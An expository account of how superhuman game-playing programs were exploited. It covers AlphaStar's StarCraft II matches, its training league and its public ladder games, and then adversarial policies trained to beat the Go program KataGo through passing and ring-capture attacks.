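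The match against MaNa was a harder test than the one against TLO. TLO was a Zerg professional who had to play as Protoss, because AlphaStar had learned only Protoss against Protoss. MaNa specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. All the games took place on one map, Catalyst, which AlphaStar had trained on.

The players also faced a different AlphaStar agent in each game, drawn from hundreds that DeepMind had trained against one another in a league. Young writes that the players often spotted a weakness during a game and felt they could have exploited it in a rematch, but they never met the same agent again. According to a member of the StarCraft forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), TLO did not know at the time that his opponent changed between games. If so, anything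 he learned about one agent could have misled him about the next.

There was a game-theoretic reason for changing agents. DeepMind drew them from what it calls the Nash distribution of the league, the mixture of agents that was hardest for the other agents to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws each option a third of the time can't be exploited, even though each throw loses to another. The AlphaStar agents were roughly like those throws. Each had its own preferred style, and an opponent who didn't know which agent was coming couldn't prepare the right counter.

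So the 10–0 score is evidence about the mixture, and much weaker evidence about any one agent. The calculation used for the ten-game streak against OpenAI Five puts AlphaStar's average win rate above 74%, but only for a professional's first game against an unfamiliar agent. If every agent had a serious flaw that took one game to find and a second game to use, AlphaStar could still have won all ten. DeepMind also calculated the mixture only from games between agents, so people could still have plans that the mixture handled badly.

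MaNa could still learn about habits that the agents had in common. He said later that he had not realised during the December games that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept its economy going behind it. When he saw it preparing a large early army, he expected to lose within a minute, so he spent too much on defence and neglected his own economy. He thought his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage.

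### How far speed explains the December wins

The December wins would be weaker evidence of good strategy if AlphaStar had won mainly by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person can. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed.

These averages are misleading because human players take many actions that have no effect on the game. Korzekwa reviewed the replays and found that in one game MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching between his workers and a building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where nearly every action had a purpose.

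Korzekwa then compared five-second bursts during combat. In 15 games between professionals, the peaks were usually between 200 and 350 APM, and he found no clear case above about 450 after allowing for repeated or unrelated commands. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 APM or more in each of its wins over MaNa. He concluded that speed had probably decided the match, but this was harder to prove than many critics thought. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

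Speed also affected which strategies AlphaStar learned. In the fourth game against MaNa, it controlled several groups of stalkers around the battlefield at once and beat an army with many immortals, which would normally win that fight. Massing stalkers was a good plan for an agent with this control, but the win doesn't show that the plan would work without it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* quotes an observer who saw AlphaStar's strategies become more varied soon after DeepMind tightened the limits on its speed.

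### The live game

On 24 January, MaNa played a new agent that had to move a camera around the map, as humans do. It could see details and give orders only within the area on its screen, whereas the December agents could see every visible part of the map at once.

MaNa built more workers than human players considered efficient, as the league's agents had learned to do and had done in the December games. He said afterwards that this had worked out well.

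AlphaStar still started better, as PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* also reported. The agent raided MaNa's workers with oracles and built a large army, mostly stalkers, which then set out for MaNa's base.

MaNa loaded immortals into a warp prism and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. Young writes in The Escapist that the immortals could do some damage but were no serious threat to AlphaStar, which could have ignored them and attacked MaNa's base. Instead, AlphaStar turned its whole army around. When the army got home, MaNa picked up his immortals and flew them away. AlphaStar's army set out again, MaNa came back with the warp prism, and the army turned around once more.

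AlphaStar could have countered the warp prism by leaving a few stalkers at home, building defensive structures near its workers, or building one or two phoenixes to shoot it down. Phoenixes were the most obvious counter, and AlphaStar already had the building that produces them because it also produces oracles. Some of the December agents had used phoenixes a lot, but this one kept building oracles, which could not attack the warp prism.

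The drops mattered because they gained MaNa time. AlphaStar had the larger army early on, and its best chance was to attack before MaNa had enough immortals to defend himself. Each time its army went home to deal with a drop, it delayed that attack while MaNa kept producing units. One transport and a few units were enough to hold back AlphaStar's entire army, so the drops helped MaNa a lot even when they killed little.

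MaNa attacked once he had enough immortals. AlphaStar's defence was confused and too weak. In the discussion that gwern started during the broadcast, one viewer recalled the commentators (Artosis and RotterdaM, according to Blizzard's *Watch the DeepMind*) asking where AlphaStar's units were. gwern had noticed a group of them walk past MaNa's army without fighting. MaNa destroyed AlphaStar's army and won the game.

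### Why AlphaStar kept turning back

The camera was a popular explanation for the loss. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages. Korzekwa also thought the camera mattered. This agent seemed worse than the earlier ones at handling events in two places and less willing to split its army, perhaps because it had to remember what was happening off screen.

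The camera could explain why some units did nothing during the final attack, since AlphaStar could not give them orders unless they were in view. It is a poor explanation for the response to the drops, because AlphaStar detected the warp prism and reacted to it every time. One member argued in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* that this reaction was perfectly consistent and that MaNa exploited the consistency. The camera also did not prevent AlphaStar from building a phoenix.

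The new agent had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the league that produced MaNa's December opponents. Korzekwa compares it to the agents that played TLO, which had trained for about the same time and lost 94% of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa. If the new agent was as weak, MaNa's win is much less surprising.

But DeepMind trained the camera agent against the existing league, so unlike the earlier agents, it had strong opponents from the start. DeepMind reported that its camera version reached over 7,000 MMR on the internal leaderboard, almost as high as a new full-view agent trained the same way. It is not completely clear that this rating belongs to the exact agent MaNa beat. If it does, that agent was about as strong as those that had beaten him 5–0, at least against other agents.

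An agent with a high internal rating could still have gaps in what it had learned because, as Korzekwa points out, training could prepare it only for tactics that other agents used. If few agents in the league repeatedly made drops and retreated, AlphaStar would have been unlikely to learn that bringing its whole army home was a mistake. That response might even work well against a single drop, since a large army easily beats a few immortals that stay to fight, but it does serious harm when the opponent keeps leaving and coming back.

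Young was only partly right to blame AlphaStar's inability to learn during the game. Its policy was frozen, but the network had a memory that carried information from earlier in the game, so it could have responded differently to the third drop than to the first. It had apparently not learned to do so in training.

The best explanation for the repeated retreats is therefore a gap in what AlphaStar had learned. The shorter training may have left that gap, and the camera may have made it harder for AlphaStar to defend in two places. David Silver, who also worked on AlphaStar, said MaNa seemed to have found and exploited a weakness, but he could not say whether the camera, the shorter training or different training opponents had caused it.

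DeepMind could have separated some of these causes by testing MaNa's drops against its other agents. It had trained a new agent with the full view alongside the camera agent, for the same seven days and against the same league. If the drops had worked equally well against that agent, the camera could not have been the main problem. Tests against the December agents would have shown whether they had the same weakness.

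### One game, several successes

MaNa's win is better evidence of an exploit than Lee Sedol's fourth game against AlphaGo. Lee's wedge worked once, in a position he could not expect to reach again, whereas MaNa caused the same error several times. Each time, it is clear what he did, how AlphaStar responded and why this helped him. Korzekwa notes that professionals don't win tournament games by making an opponent repeat the same obvious mistake, because a good human player would soon stop making it.

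All the drops took place in one game, against the same army and buildings and with the same early history, so they don't show that the trick would win repeatedly. If AlphaStar had happened to build a phoenix in another game, the trick might have failed at once. MaNa was also one of the best players in the world, so, as with Lee, general skill could explain a single win.

DeepMind released replays of the games, so other players could study how MaNa had won, but they could not play against the agent themselves. MaNa had no chance to try his drops against the same agent in a second game, and no weaker player had the chance to copy them, though these were the obvious next tests.

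## AlphaStar's training league and its games on the public ladder, 2019

After MaNa's win, DeepMind trained a new AlphaStar in a league that included exploiter agents. The final version played 90 anonymous games on the ladder, StarCraft II's ranked online matchmaking system, and lost 29. The recordings show that some simple plans still worked against it, but few of the people who used them could have known they were playing AlphaStar.

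### The agents in the league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's training. DeepMind first trained one network for each race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then refined these networks on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 MMR. Imitation alone produced agents better than 84% of human players.

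Twelve agents started from these networks and trained against one another for 44 days. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which eventually held almost 900 copies. Every copy remained available as an opponent, so a strategy stayed in the league after the agent that developed it had stopped using it.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When it adds a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
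|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen copies, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier copies if it is losing badly | When it wins over 70% of its games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen copies | When it wins over 70% of its games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

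The main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They had to do well against everyone.

A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents. It could use a crude plan that would lose to any other opponent, as long as the main agents could not counter it. If it won fewer than 20% of its games against them, it spent half its time playing their earlier copies, which were easier to beat. After adding a copy of the exploiter to the league, DeepMind reset it to the imitation network so that it would look for a new weakness instead of refining the old plan.

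League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The main exploiters did not attack the league exploiters, which could therefore keep using strategies with obvious weaknesses.

A main exploiter might, for example, discover an early attack that wins 80% of its games. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the main agents play against it repeatedly until they learn to stop the attack. The exploiter itself starts again from the imitation network. In principle, the league automates what OpenAI's developers did by hand in 2017, when they added Pajkatt's magic wand to the one-on-one bot's training.

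### How the league chose opponents

The exploiters would have been of little use if the main agents had rarely played against them. Instead of choosing evenly among past opponents, as ordinary fictitious self-play does, DeepMind used a weighted version called prioritised fictitious self-play. It chose opponent B with probability

P(B) = (1 − x_B)^p / Σ (1 − x_C)^p

Here x_B is the agent's win rate against B, and the sum runs over every candidate opponent C. The number p sets how strongly the formula favours difficult opponents. For an agent with three possible opponents, it gives these results:

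| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Share of games if chosen evenly | Share with p = 1 | Share with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 33.3% | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| B | 60% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 19.8% |
| C | 20% | 33.3% | 61.5% | 79.0% |

The effect is greater in a large league. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 opponents but only 10% against one exploiter. If opponents are chosen evenly, the exploiter appears in 1% of the games, and the agent could ignore it and still win 94% overall. With p = 2, the exploiter appears in about 77% of the games, so the agent can't ignore it.

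A weak agent learns little from opponents that always beat it, so DeepMind weighted opponents by x(1 − x) for main exploiters and struggling main agents. This weighting favours opponents of about the same strength. In the example, B would get almost half of the games.

The formula can only select from strategies that some agent in the league has already played. The exploiters had to find those strategies, and they always started from an imitation of human play because, in DeepMind's tests, agents trained without any human data barely learned to play. But Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, argues that the training discouraged new tactics, because it penalised agents for moving far from the imitation network and rewarded them for following human build orders. An exploiter was therefore much more likely to find a variation on ordinary human play than something completely new.

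### What the exploiters added

To measure the effect of the exploiters, DeepMind trained smaller leagues that played only Protoss against Protoss on one map.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Elo is a rating system from chess, and DeepMind calculated these ratings from games against a fixed set of test agents. DeepMind measured exploitability by relative population performance, which is one league's expected score against another when each uses the mixture of its agents that is hardest for the other to exploit.

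Both measures improved a lot when DeepMind added exploiters. But the second describes the best mixture of a league's agents, and a mixture can be hard to exploit even if each agent in it has a serious weakness. People on the ladder faced one main agent for each race, so the 62% is good evidence that the league as a whole was hard to exploit, but weaker evidence that those agents were.

DeepMind also found that as training went on, the main exploiters won less often against the main agents, and the main agents did better against 17 test strategies that had been kept out of the league. Few cycles formed among the main agents alone. The full league had about 3 million cycles in which three agents each beat the next at least 70% of the time. Almost all of these involved an exploiter, and only about 200 involved just main agents.

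A separate test showed why DeepMind did not rely on self-play. An agent trained only against current opponents reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also played past ones, but it forgot more about how to beat past versions. During training, its win rate against its hardest past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

These results support DeepMind's claim that the league made AlphaStar more robust. They don't show how much weakness was left, because every opponent in the tests came from DeepMind's own training. The main exploiters may have started losing because the main agents had few weaknesses left, or because the remaining ones were too hard to find in 4 billion steps of training that started from an imitation of human play.

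### The ladder test

In July 2019 *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, published by StarCraft II's maker Blizzard, announced that AlphaStar would play on the game's European ladder. Players had to opt in to face it, and most did. Blizzard paired them with AlphaStar by the usual matchmaking rules and did not reveal when it was playing. PC Gamer's *The StarCraft 2 AI that kicked ass in January* reported that the results counted towards players' ratings like those of any other game.

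DeepMind tested three frozen versions: the imitation network, the main agents after 27 days in the league, and the main agents after 44 days. The three versions played 360 games in total, and the final version played 90 of them.

DeepMind also tightened the limits that critics had complained about in January. AlphaStar now played through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who had lost to the earlier version and now advised DeepMind, thought the new one felt fair.

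Liu disagrees, noting that AlphaStar could still select its own units when they were off camera and never clicked on the wrong one. In the final Protoss games, it averaged 124 effective actions a minute, excluding camera movements, compared with 78 for its opponents. This advantage matters when looking for weaknesses, because an agent that wins most battles through precise control can survive strategic mistakes that would make a human lose the game.

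The final version achieved these results:

| AlphaStar's race | Won | Lost | Rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 5 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 12 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 12 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest of the ladder's seven leagues. Of the about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, roughly 60 were rated above the Protoss agent and 220 above the Zerg agent.

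AlphaStar's 68% win rate in these games is not comparable to OpenAI Five's 99.4% in the Arena, because matchmaking is designed to pair players of similar strength, while anyone could enter the Arena.

### Attacks from buildings near AlphaStar's bases

DeepMind published replays of the ladder games. Liu went through all 90 games played by the final version and wrote a short description of each. Many of the losses began with the opponent putting up buildings close to AlphaStar's bases.

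The best-known plan of this kind is the cannon rush. A Protoss player sends a worker to the enemy base and secretly builds a pylon, which supplies power to nearby buildings. The worker then adds photon cannons, stationary guns that can destroy the base from close range. The defender has to find and destroy the buildings before the cannons are finished. Terran players can do something similar with bunkers or hidden barracks, and Zerg players with stationary defences called spine crawlers.

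In one Protoss game, the opponent placed two pylons in a narrow space with a cannon between them. AlphaStar had learned a basic defence and sent its workers to attack the buildings, as a good human player might, but the workers split up among the targets and failed to destroy the cannon in time. AlphaStar later held off the attack with an immortal and two defensive buildings, but then two oracles flew in and killed all its workers.

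Liu describes 18 games in which the opponent attacked with cannons, bunkers, spine crawlers or barracks near AlphaStar's bases. AlphaStar lost 14 of them.

| AlphaStar's race | Games with such an attack | Lost | Other games | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 4 | 3 | 26 | 2 |
| Terran | 6 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| Zerg | 8 | 7 | 22 | 5 |
| All | 18 | 14 | 72 | 15 |

The difference appears within each league, so it does not come from stronger players choosing these attacks. Grandmasters won all nine games in which they used them and 10 of their other 33. Players in Master, the league below, won four of eight games with them and three of 37 without. Most of the Master players who beat AlphaStar used these attacks, which suggests that the plan mattered more than general skill.

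These counts are rough because Liu's descriptions are only a line or two long, and he was more likely to mention an early attack if it decided the game. Some of his notes also contain mistakes, such as the same comment under two different games. But the gap would disappear only if he had left out many failed attacks.

The cannon rush was also one of the 17 strategies that DeepMind had used to test the league. AlphaStar improved against those test agents, but people still won seven of the nine games in which they built cannons near its bases. One likely reason is that people place the buildings in more awkward positions than the test agents did. If so, AlphaStar had learned to handle the usual cannon rush without learning the general principle behind the defence.

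### Poor scouting

AlphaStar often failed to look for these attacks. The Zerg agent never sent a worker to scout and relied on overlords, flying units that are much slower, so it found some early attacks too late. The Terran agent sent workers to search the area around its own base, but only against other Terrans. The Protoss agent scouted in 15 of its 16 games against Terran and Zerg, but Liu saw no scouting in its games against Protoss, the race that can use the cannon rush.

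AlphaStar did not always respond to what it scouted, so better scouting would have solved only part of the problem. In one game, the Terran agent found hidden barracks, immediately built a bunker and won. In another, a Protoss worker saw that its Zerg opponent had not built a second base, a common sign of an early attack. AlphaStar did not react, and it lost to spine crawlers.

The failure to scout may have been a reasonable result of the training. A worker sent to scout stops gathering resources, so scouting is worthwhile only if opponents attack early often enough. If few agents in the league still used early attacks near the end of training, the main agents would have won more games by not scouting. People on the ladder used such attacks in a fifth of the games Liu describes.

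### Other repeated mistakes

Liu also found mistakes that AlphaStar kept repeating within a single game. Most appear in only one or two of the 90 replays.

| What AlphaStar handled badly | Games | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Its army kept chasing one transport | 2 (Zerg) | 2 |
| The opponent blocked an entrance with buildings | 2 (Zerg, Terran) | 2 |
| It kept trying to build where the rules forbid it | 2 (Terran) | 2 |
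| Invisible units attacked its army | 1 (Protoss) | 1 |
| Battlecruisers kept raiding its workers | 1 (Zerg) | 1 |
| Both sides attacked each other's bases at once | 1 (Zerg) | 1 |

In two games, a Protoss player used a warp prism (a flying transport) and two strong units to keep the Zerg agent's army busy for a long time. Liu compares one of these games to MaNa's win in January. The new agents had trained for 44 days rather than seven, so short training alone can't explain this weakness. But Liu reports no such loss for the Protoss agent, which played the same race as the agent MaNa beat. The Zerg agent also won another game despite successful drops in several places.

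In one game, a Terran player blocked the entrance to their base with supply depots, buildings often used as a wall. AlphaStar's Zerg agent had the advantage but never attacked. Its army moved back and forth outside, while a human would have broken through the wall or gone around it. In another game, the Terran agent's fast vehicles circled outside a blocked base.

Zerg players can spread creep, a living layer on the ground that other races cannot build on. When one opponent covered the site of AlphaStar's next base with creep, the Terran agent tried to build there at 10:49, 11:50, 12:07 and 14:30. The game rejected the order each time, and AlphaStar wasted about five minutes. Liu noted the same mistake in a second game. The Zerg agent once failed to place an important building because a worker stood on the site. It never tried again, and it lost the game.

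**Invisible units.** Zerg lurkers attack from underground, where the enemy can't see or hit them without a detector. The Protoss agent's army repeatedly walked into the lurkers and retreated for several minutes, but AlphaStar did not build a detector. Liu wonders whether it had ever learned that invisible units require one. But he also describes AlphaStar having a detector earlier in the game and not replacing it after the opponent killed it, which suggests a narrower problem.

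AlphaStar, playing as Zerg, was close to winning a game when its opponent began to raid its workers with battlecruisers, large warships that can teleport across the map. AlphaStar found no good response and eventually sent its unarmed overlords straight into the battlecruisers. The tactic did not always work. In an earlier game, a single battlecruiser died during a raid and AlphaStar won.

A player loses when all their buildings are gone, however large their army is. One game became a base trade, in which the two armies attacked each other's bases. AlphaStar had the larger army, but the human destroyed buildings faster and protected their own. AlphaStar's units wandered around the map instead of looking for the human's last buildings, and AlphaStar did not build any of its own in a safe place.

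It is hard to know how many of these mistakes decided a game. A strong player will usually find a mistake in any lost game, and AlphaStar may already have been losing when it made some of these. It had been ahead in the battlecruiser game, so its mistake there is probably why it lost.

Liu attributes the mistakes to AlphaStar's inability to reason and plan. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, the journal version of his study, says AlphaStar was also limited in scouting and changing tactics. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) describes a case where AlphaStar built no defences against oracles before they raided its base, and criticises it for sticking to fixed combinations of units.

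Gaps in training explain most of these cases at least as well as Liu's view does. An agent that had often lost to walls or lurkers could have learned to counter them without any general ability to reason. The attempts to build on creep are the strongest evidence for Liu's view, since the game rejected the order each time and AlphaStar still did not change its plan.

### How anonymity limited deliberate exploitation

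DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity because it wanted to know how AlphaStar would do when, in Blizzard's words as quoted by Packt Hub, "players use their usual mix of strategies". If people had known they were playing AlphaStar, they would have played differently, and its rating would not have been comparable with a human's.

But this made the ladder a poor place to look for exploits. A player who lost to AlphaStar did not know there was anything to study. CGTN's *Where's AlphaStar?* (2019) reported that players were searching for the program and that some had faced it without knowing. Even someone who recognised it could not ask for a rematch, because matchmaking chose the opponents. Players also had a reason not to experiment, since a loss lowered their rating.

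DeepMind stopped testing the 27-day version of AlphaStar because some people had recognised it after 50 games, although its rating was still rising. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts to make them harder to identify. This protected the measurement of AlphaStar's strength, but it also prevented players who were learning how to find AlphaStar from trying to exploit it.

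There were also few games. If one player in a hundred would use a certain winning plan in an ordinary game, the plan has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30 games against one agent. The replays are therefore weak evidence that an agent had no exploitable weakness, even if they don't show one. People in the Arena, by contrast, knew they were playing the AI and could keep trying to beat it.

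AlphaStar's openings were very predictable, which would also have helped anyone deliberately trying to exploit it. In 28 of its 30 games, the Zerg agent built a second base and then attacked with ravagers, a type of artillery unit. The Protoss agent opened nearly every game with two kinds of raiding unit, adepts and then oracles. A player who knew they would meet the Zerg agent could have planned the whole game around its usual opening, which MaNa could not do in his December games.

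This predictability follows from the training. The league trained each main agent towards a best response to a mixture of opponents, and a best response can be completely one-sided, like always throwing rock against opponents that favour scissors. The weighting towards difficult opponents counteracts this only while the league contains an opponent that throws paper, because the main agent then soon plays most of its games against that opponent.

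### What the ladder shows about the league

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games do not directly measure AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They base their claim that the league made AlphaStar harder to exploit on the internal tests, which are convincing as a comparison with training without exploiters. In DeepMind's announcement, MaNa said he enjoyed the new version's games but could still spot weaknesses.

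The replays are a reason to doubt that the remaining weaknesses were small. Early attacks from nearby buildings beat the Zerg agent in seven of eight games, including four of the five in which Master players used them. Master players won only one of their other 11 games against it. This is close to what one would expect from an exploit, which works repeatedly against a frozen policy, even for players who would otherwise nearly always lose.

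No player is known to have chosen an early attack because it had already worked against AlphaStar. The players probably chose it independently, as they would against a human. This strengthens the evidence in one respect, because the attacks succeeded without special preparation. But eight games are too few to give a reliable win rate, and "early attack" covers several plans that may have worked for different reasons.

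Digital Trends reported that people also tried to beat AlphaStar at BlizzCon 2019, Blizzard's convention. They knew what they were playing, so the games came closer to a deliberate search for weaknesses. Identifying an exploit from those games, though, would require a record of the methods people tried and how often each one won.

DeepMind could easily have run a better test by letting volunteers play the frozen Zerg agent openly, showing them the replays of its losses, and counting how often they won with a cannon rush. It published the replays and an outline of the training code, so outsiders could study how AlphaStar had lost but could not play against it.

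## Adversaries trained by algorithm, 2020 to 2026

KataGo is an open-source Go program that anyone can download and run for as long as they like, which they can't do with AlphaStar. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their program plays Go at the level of a novice, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

### How to train an opponent for one program

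Researchers first freeze the program under attack, which they call the victim, so that it becomes part of the environment. They then train a new policy by having it play the victim many times, rewarding it only for winning. AlphaStar's main exploiters had a similar task, but the agents they attacked kept learning.

The attacker needs a lot of access. Wang and colleagues had to play the victim many thousands of times, feed any position they chose into its network, and read the output. They did not use the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who can run a copy of a program, whether open-source or commercial, often has this much access. During a game the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

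Adam Gleave and colleagues had introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. An adversary could often beat these robots just by causing small changes in their movements. But the robots performed below human level, and that alone may explain why they were vulnerable.

Timbers and colleagues applied a similar method to Go. Their opponent won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that did not search, and 65% when the copy made 800 visits per move (more visits mean a deeper search). Nobody had tested this copy against people, but Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength at 800 visits was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. KataGo was a harder target, since they estimate that it is superhuman with more than 128 visits.

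### A search that predicts the victim's mistakes

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, much as AlphaGo did. In an ordinary search, a program also uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the program. An adversary that predicted KataGo's replies this way would be wrong most of the time, because the two programs play very differently.

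Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search. It still picks the adversary's moves by the usual rule, but it draws KataGo's moves at random, weighted by the probabilities from KataGo's own policy network.

The adversary can then plan moves that exploit KataGo's mistakes. Suppose a move loses to one correct reply and wins against every other. An ordinary search would reject the move once it found the correct reply, but the modified search rates it highly if KataGo's network rarely chooses that reply.

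This search underestimates KataGo, because it predicts what KataGo would play without searching. A more accurate version runs a KataGo search at every step where KataGo is to move, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits in each of those searches. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler version, which missed some wins. In five games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary reached a winning position and then lost. The more accurate version found the winning move in all five positions. Simulating KataGo with ten visits was enough in two of them, but another required 100,000.

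### Starting against weak versions

The adversary began with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's. Wang and colleagues had ruled out starting from KataGo's weights, and they expected a random start to encourage unusual strategies. In a later experiment, an adversary that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps.

A player that moves at random loses every game to a strong program, so it has no wins to learn from. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict other things, such as which player will end up owning each point, so it can still learn something about Go from a lost game.

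Wang and colleagues also started the adversary against weak opponents. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history, so the adversary that later beat KataGo at superhuman settings could first play a very early version that did not search. When it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After ten earlier versions, it reached the strongest network then available. The researchers then increased KataGo's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate before each step.

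They trained two adversaries, one that wins through passing and one that captures a ring of stones. Their costs were very different:

| Program | Training cost in GPU-days | Share of KataGo's cost | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 |
| Ring adversary | 2,223 | 14.0% | 1.0 million |
| KataGo | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |

A GPU-day here is one day of computing on a V100, a data-centre chip. The ring adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo but used 14% as much computing power, because KataGo searched deeply in the later games. Much of that training was not essential, since an earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

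*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute. It searches for game settings that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent.

### The passing attack

The adversary that took less computing to train exploited how computers score Go. Under the rules KataGo used, a game ends when both players pass, and the computer scores the board as it stands. Human players would first agree on which stones were dead and remove them. The computer leaves them on the board, so a dead enemy stone inside an area stops that area from counting as territory.

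The adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could capture these stones but passes without doing so. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. KataGo gets no points for the areas that contain enemy stones, so the adversary wins with the points from its corner.

Against KataGo without search, this worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move in these games, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and its winning margin at about 134 points on average. One more pass ended the game, and KataGo lost by about 86 points.

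Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo play by human conventions, and KataGo had trained under the rules by which it lost. Its pass was therefore a real failure, although some people thought KataGo was following a human custom under which passing would have been reasonable. The failure is narrow, though, because it depends on a scoring rule that few human players use, and a little search prevents it. The adversary won only 15% of its games when KataGo used 8 visits, and could not exploit KataGo at all with 32 or more.

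Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack with a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

But the rule created a new weakness. Sometimes two groups are in a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone and pass if no other useful moves remain. The new rule forced KataGo to move and lose its stones, and another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

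### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones that forms a closed ring:

1. It places a small group where KataGo can easily surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures every stone in it at once.

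The adversary opens so badly that, in one game the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. In a typical game the estimate stays above 99% until near the end, then collapses, often one move before the capture. KataGo usually has plenty of time to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere even though a human player would see the danger.

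More search makes the attack less reliable but doesn't stop it. These results are for KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are rough because each comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, KataGo probably loses more often than it wins at that setting, where one move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The result at 4,096 visits is much more precise and implies that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1.

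To see whether deeper search would fix KataGo's mistakes, Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. But the adversary had adapted to deeper search. When it beat KataGo searching with 10 million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six in games where KataGo searched less deeply. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

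The ring attack is much more serious than the passing attack because it does not depend on an unusual scoring rule, it works against KataGo at strengths far beyond any human's, and no simple ban on one kind of move would prevent it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's summary, calls it a substantial vulnerability that neither the team nor KataGo's main developer, David Wu, had managed to fix.

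The adversary is weak at ordinary Go, so its general skill cannot explain these wins. In a month of public play on KGS, an online Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ended up ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it as both Black and White.

### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

Wu gave an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on defences. Whether a surrounded group survives can depend on its liberties, the space inside it, the health of the groups around it and many other details. Self-play produces enough ordinary fights for the network to learn how these details interact. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and too little of what the network learns about ordinary groups transfers to them, so it can misjudge even rings that humans find simple.

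Wang and colleagues found traces of this inside the network. They compared its activity in two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, while activity in the layer before differed little. Later training on ring positions changed the activity of the same channels. These results suggest where the network processes rings, but don't yet show what it calculates about them.

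### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without computer help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that other people had set up and the strongest program available on the server at the time. If the games are a fair sample, Pelrine's true win rate was above 72% with 95% confidence.

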